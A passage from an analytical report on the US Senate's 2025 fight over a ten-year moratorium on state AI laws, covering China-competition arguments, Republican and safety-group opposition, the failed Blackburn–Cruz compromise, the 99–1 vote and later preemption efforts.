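In one large concession, Alexander says that Colorado's AI Act and similar laws mostly burden the schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. Some small organisations might never adopt AI as a result, and a lead in computing power does little to make up for that. He thinks China expects its models to trail for a decade and hopes to win by using slightly weaker ones in factories, drones and public services. Cruz had said in May that American dominance depended on adoption as well as innovation, and his argument is strongest on adoption.

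The argument still applies to very few laws. MultiState found that no state enacted a Colorado-style law against algorithmic discrimination in 2025. Virginia's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it, and Colorado postponed its own until the end of June 2026. Congress could have overridden Colorado's act without suspending other state AI laws.

### China's own rules

If regulation made countries lose the AI race, China should be losing it. Sheehan (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years. A 2023 regulation requires companies to register generative models with the government and test them before public release. In the tests, a model is asked thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, including "incitement to subvert state power", and must give the "correct" answer to at least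 90 percent. Companies must also screen their training data.

At first these rules slowed Chinese companies down. Some waited several months for permission, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. China's best models were already well behind when the regulation took effect, and the gap looked likely to widen. Instead Chinese developers largely caught up, and by early 2025 the company DeepSeek had a model good enough that American technology stocks lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value.

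Sheehan credits China's gains to research talent, engineering and capital, which he thinks matter far more than policy, and not to the rules. His evidence therefore shows that a country can regulate AI heavily and still gain ground, but not that regulating helps, since China might have gained faster without the tests.

Supporters of the moratorium have a good reply, which is that Chinese developers face a single set of national requirements, however onerous, while American developers could face fifty. Altman had asked the Senate for something similar when he called for one light federal framework. Sheehan's comparison can't rebut this point, because China's experience provides no evidence about the effects of fifty different sets of regional AI rules.

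The reply is an argument for a federal law, but the moratorium did not contain one. It would have blocked state AI rules for up to ten years, in the hope that Congress would pass a law in the meantime. Sheehan also says that China's approach worked partly because the government issued narrow rules on specific problems and revised them quickly. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, American states were also moving in 2025 from broad laws like Colorado's towards targeted ones.

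### Trust and adoption

Some conservatives cited competition with China as a reason to regulate AI. In December 2025, when Republicans were considering another attempt at preemption, Autumn Dorsey, a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (Dorsey, 2025) that the United States would lose by regulating too little. She reasons that China can order its people to use AI, while the United States has to persuade its citizens, only 39 percent of whom see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 83 percent of Chinese people. She also cites a survey in which 81 percent of respondents said they would trust AI more if laws governed its use. She concludes that Congress should pass federal standards first, and only then preempt the state laws that conflict with them.

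The argument is weakest where it assumes that more trust would lead to more use. People who tell a pollster that regulation would reassure them may not behave differently once they have it. *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a study of state AI laws for the Institute for Family Studies (Hayden, 2026), reports that ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 500 million to more than 900 million in about a year. That figure is worldwide, but it suggests that people will use products they have doubts about. Trust probably matters more to a hospital or a bank, where a bad decision can bring a lawsuit. Colorado's law would burden those same users, so it might encourage adoption by reassuring patients but discourage it by adding paperwork. Nobody in this debate has measured which effect is larger.

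### The gap since the vote

At the May 2025 hearing, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said the American lead was about six months. A year later, Sheehan judged that American companies had regained some of their advantage because they had more capital and computing power, citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. In late 2026, the strongest models are still American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind.

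The states kept their AI laws during this period and added new ones. The US lead might have been longer without them, but seventeen months after the Senate rejected Cruz's moratorium, there is no sign of the surrender he predicted.

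## The opponents, the failed compromise and the 99–1 vote

Few Republican senators had studied the House's moratorium text in May, but most were receptive to its aims, according to NOTUS's *Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision*. Mike Rounds of South Dakota said a "hodgepodge" of state rules would slow AI development and help America's adversaries. Cruz needed nearly every Republican, though. An amendment to remove part of a bill fails on a tie, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove the moratorium, he could lose only three of the 53 Republicans.

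### Why some Republicans opposed it

Josh Hawley of Missouri, a long-standing critic of large technology companies, was one of the first to object. He told NOTUS that Republicans were supposed to be the party of individual rights. He said that people needed more control over their data, songs and writing in the age of AI, and that the moratorium would stop states from giving it to them.

Populists outside Congress also accused the companies of silencing conservatives online. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project, said on Steve Bannon's *War Room* show that the moratorium would give Big Tech "the green light to censor conservatives." Axios' *Where the dividing lines fall on the state AI pause* (2025) reported that he was thinking of state measures in places like Florida and Texas. His worry was plausible, because software that ranks or removes posts could well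 count as an automated decision system. Cruz had the opposite fear, that Democratic states would use AI rules to force left-wing views on chatbots, but a ban that blocked state AI laws in Colorado would also block them in Texas.

Marsha Blackburn wanted to keep state protections for artists and children because Congress had provided so few of its own. "This body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, according to the Congressional Record (2025). She cited online privacy and two stalled bills, the NO FAKES Act and the COPIED Act. Parents whose children had died after online harm made a similar appeal. Among them was Megan Garcia, who is suing a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She wrote that, without federal action, the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability."

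Blackburn's main example from her home state was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices. Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation on 28 June that his moratorium text "explicitly and unambiguously" excluded the act, because the text did not cover laws of general applicability. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, had posted the opposite view a day or two earlier. He appreciated Cruz's revisions and accepted that overregulation and Chinese competition were real risks, but he thought the moratorium's broad definitions still put the ELVIS Act and the state's privacy law in too much danger.

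Cruz had a reasonable argument, since the act protects a singer's voice whatever technology someone uses to copy it. But Tennessee passed the act because of AI voice cloning, and a company facing a lawsuit could have argued that it was an AI law written in general terms. The company might have lost, but the risk to the act was serious enough for Tennessee to oppose the moratorium.

Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia and Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected on states' rights grounds. Greene threatened to vote against the whole budget bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium in it. Supporters replied that AI crosses state borders and that the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce. That is a good argument that Congress has authority over AI, but a weaker answer to Greene's complaint that Congress would restrict the states for ten years.

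Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the moratorium would undo AI laws her state had just passed to protect children. She told Woolf, a reporter for the newsletter Transformer, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that legislators would have to wait two years to respond, because the Texas legislature meets only every other year.

### Letters and a poll

State officials put the same objections in writing. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress in May, and 260 state legislators, from both parties and all 50 states, followed on 3 June. Seventeen Republican governors, a majority of the party's total, sent their own letter in late June. (The count of attorneys general comes from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement by Cantwell. The Verge put it at 37.)

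The governors' letter was the most awkward for Cruz, who could no longer easily present the defence of state AI laws as a left-wing project. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, organised the letter. She and the other governors supported the budget bill and "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance", but not a provision that took away their power to protect their citizens.

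Opponents could also cite a May poll of 1,022 voters by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and the polling firm Echelon Insights. Tuquero reports that 59 percent opposed a ten-year moratorium and 73 percent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. Common Sense Media was campaigning against the moratorium, so the figures call for some caution. Many of the voters also probably first heard of the clause from the pollster, since even Greene, who had voted for the bill, did not know about it until around the start of June. The poll is better evidence that voters liked the idea of AI regulation than that they were angry about this provision.

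### The safety groups' objection

While Blackburn and the state officials mostly wanted to save existing laws, groups concerned with the risks of advanced AI worried more that states would be unable to pass new ones. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, told The Texas Tribune that new problems, perhaps with jobs or online safety, were likely to appear within ten years and that states had to be able to respond. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network pointed to the lack of federal rules. He said that if the federal government did nothing and states were barred from acting, the country would be choosing "innovation over everything else."

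Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known version of this argument in a New York Times essay on 5 June. He called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", arguing that AI was advancing so fast that it could fundamentally change the world within two years. He wanted Congress to require the leading developers to publish how they test their models for serious risks and what they do about them. He suggested that this federal standard could then replace state laws. He therefore disagreed with Cruz largely about whether the federal rule or the ban on state rules should come first.

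The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas-based non-profit, made the argument to conservative voters. It planned advertisements on Fox News streaming and Newsmax that would quote past warnings by conservative politicians, including Cruz, about superhuman AI "going rogue".

Exemptions could not answer this objection, because a list of protected laws covers only the harms that legislators have already thought of. Cutting the moratorium to five years would have helped, but five years is still long if AI develops as fast as Amodei expects.

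Thierer concluded from the same fact that legislators should wait and learn before they regulate. The choice between these views depends largely on which mistake is easier to correct. A state can amend a bad AI law at its next session, but to end the moratorium early, Congress would have had to pass a new law, which would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. Even Cornyn, who was wary of federal AI rules, told The Texas Tribune he was unsure that Congress could "keep up with the evolving technology." If it couldn't, the moratorium would probably have ended without a federal law to replace it.

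### How the compromise collapsed

Blackburn had offered Cruz a two-year pause, which he dismissed. On Sunday 29 June they settled on five years, with exemptions meant to protect children and performers. Cruz said that Trump called it "a terrific agreement."

Opponents attacked the deal the next morning. They objected mainly to the "undue or disproportionate burden" test for exempt laws. More than 130 organisations said in a joint statement that many recent child-safety laws would fail it. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, thought the deal was worse than the ten-year version in one respect, because it could also restrict common-law claims, such as negligence. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had not consulted it. Songwriters of North America, whose members the exemptions were supposed to help, also opposed the deal, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's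 *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

Nguyen reconstructed the rest of Monday in The Verge article *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. At 8 a.m. Davis phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon had assumed that if Blackburn accepted the deal, it was good enough for Trump's populist supporters. Davis told him it was "actually worse than the original." Davis and Bannon spent the day urging viewers to call their senators, and Bannon phoned Blackburn to say his audience would back her if she pulled out of the deal.

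The Senate had meanwhile begun a "vote-a-rama", the long series of amendment votes before the final vote on a reconciliation bill. By 2 p.m. technology lobbyists were hearing that Blackburn might try to remove the moratorium altogether. At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on air that she had abandoned the deal, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters that she supported it. She confirmed her withdrawal at 8 p.m., less than a day after the deal. She said in a statement that the text was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" (Hendrix 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). An hour later she filed an amendment to strike the whole section, with Cantwell as co-sponsor.

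By Nguyen's count, Blackburn, Hawley and Paul brought the opponents to 50 votes, one short of what they needed. Then Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, signed on to the amendment. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had also been among the firmest Republican critics, so the opponents may have had 52.

Cruz's best remaining hope was a public statement from Trump. Davis had been urging Trump and his staff to stay out of the fight, despite what he described as heavy pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. Lobbyists heard that a statement would come at 1 a.m., but Trump never made one.

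Cruz began speaking at 4:04 a.m. on Tuesday, according to the log of the Senate Press Gallery (2025). He said the deal "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out. He blamed "outside interests" and said those who hated the deal included Communist China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and "radical leftwing groups." He left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed him, as Brown and O'Brien noted in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025). He also left out Bannon and Davis. He then withdrew the compromise and proposed that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call. Voting opened at 4:09, and by 4:24 the amendment had passed 99–1.

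Bannon and Davis claimed much of the credit, and Republican staff and technology lobbyists told Nguyen that they deserved it. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had changed her mind. The evidence that their public campaign mattered is thin. Davis said that 3,000 people had contacted senators 9,000 times, an average of only 90 contacts per senator. Davis's private appeals to the White House may have mattered more, since Trump could have kept wavering Republicans in line by speaking up. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session* attributes Blackburn's withdrawal to child-safety advocates, Republican governors and House Republicans. All of them were pressing her on the same day, so their influence is hard to separate from Bannon's.

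### Why supporters voted to remove it

Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment. He had announced on Sunday that he would not run again, which he said gave him "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit." He also opposed the budget bill, so loyalty to it does not explain his vote.

Cruz voted to remove his own provision, three days after saying that any Republican who did so would be surrendering the AI race to China. He still supported the policy, but once he had withdrawn the compromise and asked the Senate to adopt Blackburn's amendment, the moratorium could not survive the vote. Beall told Woolf that everyone had realised "the votes weren't there." A Republican who voted to keep the moratorium would have defied the party's governors and gained nothing. Cruz acknowledged on the floor that many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on it.

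Republicans also had reason to welcome the moratorium's removal, because the whole bill might have failed with it in. The Senate passed the bill that day by 51 votes to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, so one more Republican defection would have defeated it. The House then passed it by 218 to 214, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. If two Republicans had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed. Greene had already promised to vote against it if the moratorium stayed in, and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline conservatives, had asked for the moratorium's removal.

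Judging by senators' known positions, 51 or 52 would probably have voted to remove the moratorium if the outcome had been in doubt, and that assumes every Democrat would have done so. The 99–1 vote therefore overstates opposition to the moratorium, but it does show how few senators were willing to defend it once it had lost.

The Senate did not reject every form of preemption. Once the compromise was withdrawn, senators could choose only between the ten-year moratorium and no moratorium. Blackburn said that states should keep their laws "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy, which means she was willing to see federal law replace state law eventually. Cantwell also hoped the vote would lead to a national framework.

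### Later attempts

Cruz had told NOTUS in May that he would file a separate bill if the moratorium was dropped from the budget. After the vote, Guthrie, the House committee chairman who had published the original text, also promised to keep working for preemption. In late 2025 House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected.

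Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order that month, he told his administration to list state AI laws it considered a problem, so that the attorney general could challenge them. States with such laws could also lose broadband funding, according to the Associated Press. The order revived Cruz's method of pressuring states through their grants. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration would have to persuade a court to block the law or persuade the state to stop enforcing it.

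Trump's supporters remained split. In May 2026, Bannon and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, were among more than 60 allies who urged Trump to have AI models vetted before release. Most of the White House still wanted light regulation and an end to most state AI laws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

In June 2026 Obernolte, the California Republican behind the original House language, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a draft bill with three years of preemption. That is much closer to the two years Blackburn had offered Cruz than to the ten he wanted. Any bill that has not passed by January 2027, when a new Congress takes office, will lapse. Unless it goes through reconciliation, a bill will normally need 60 votes in the Senate.
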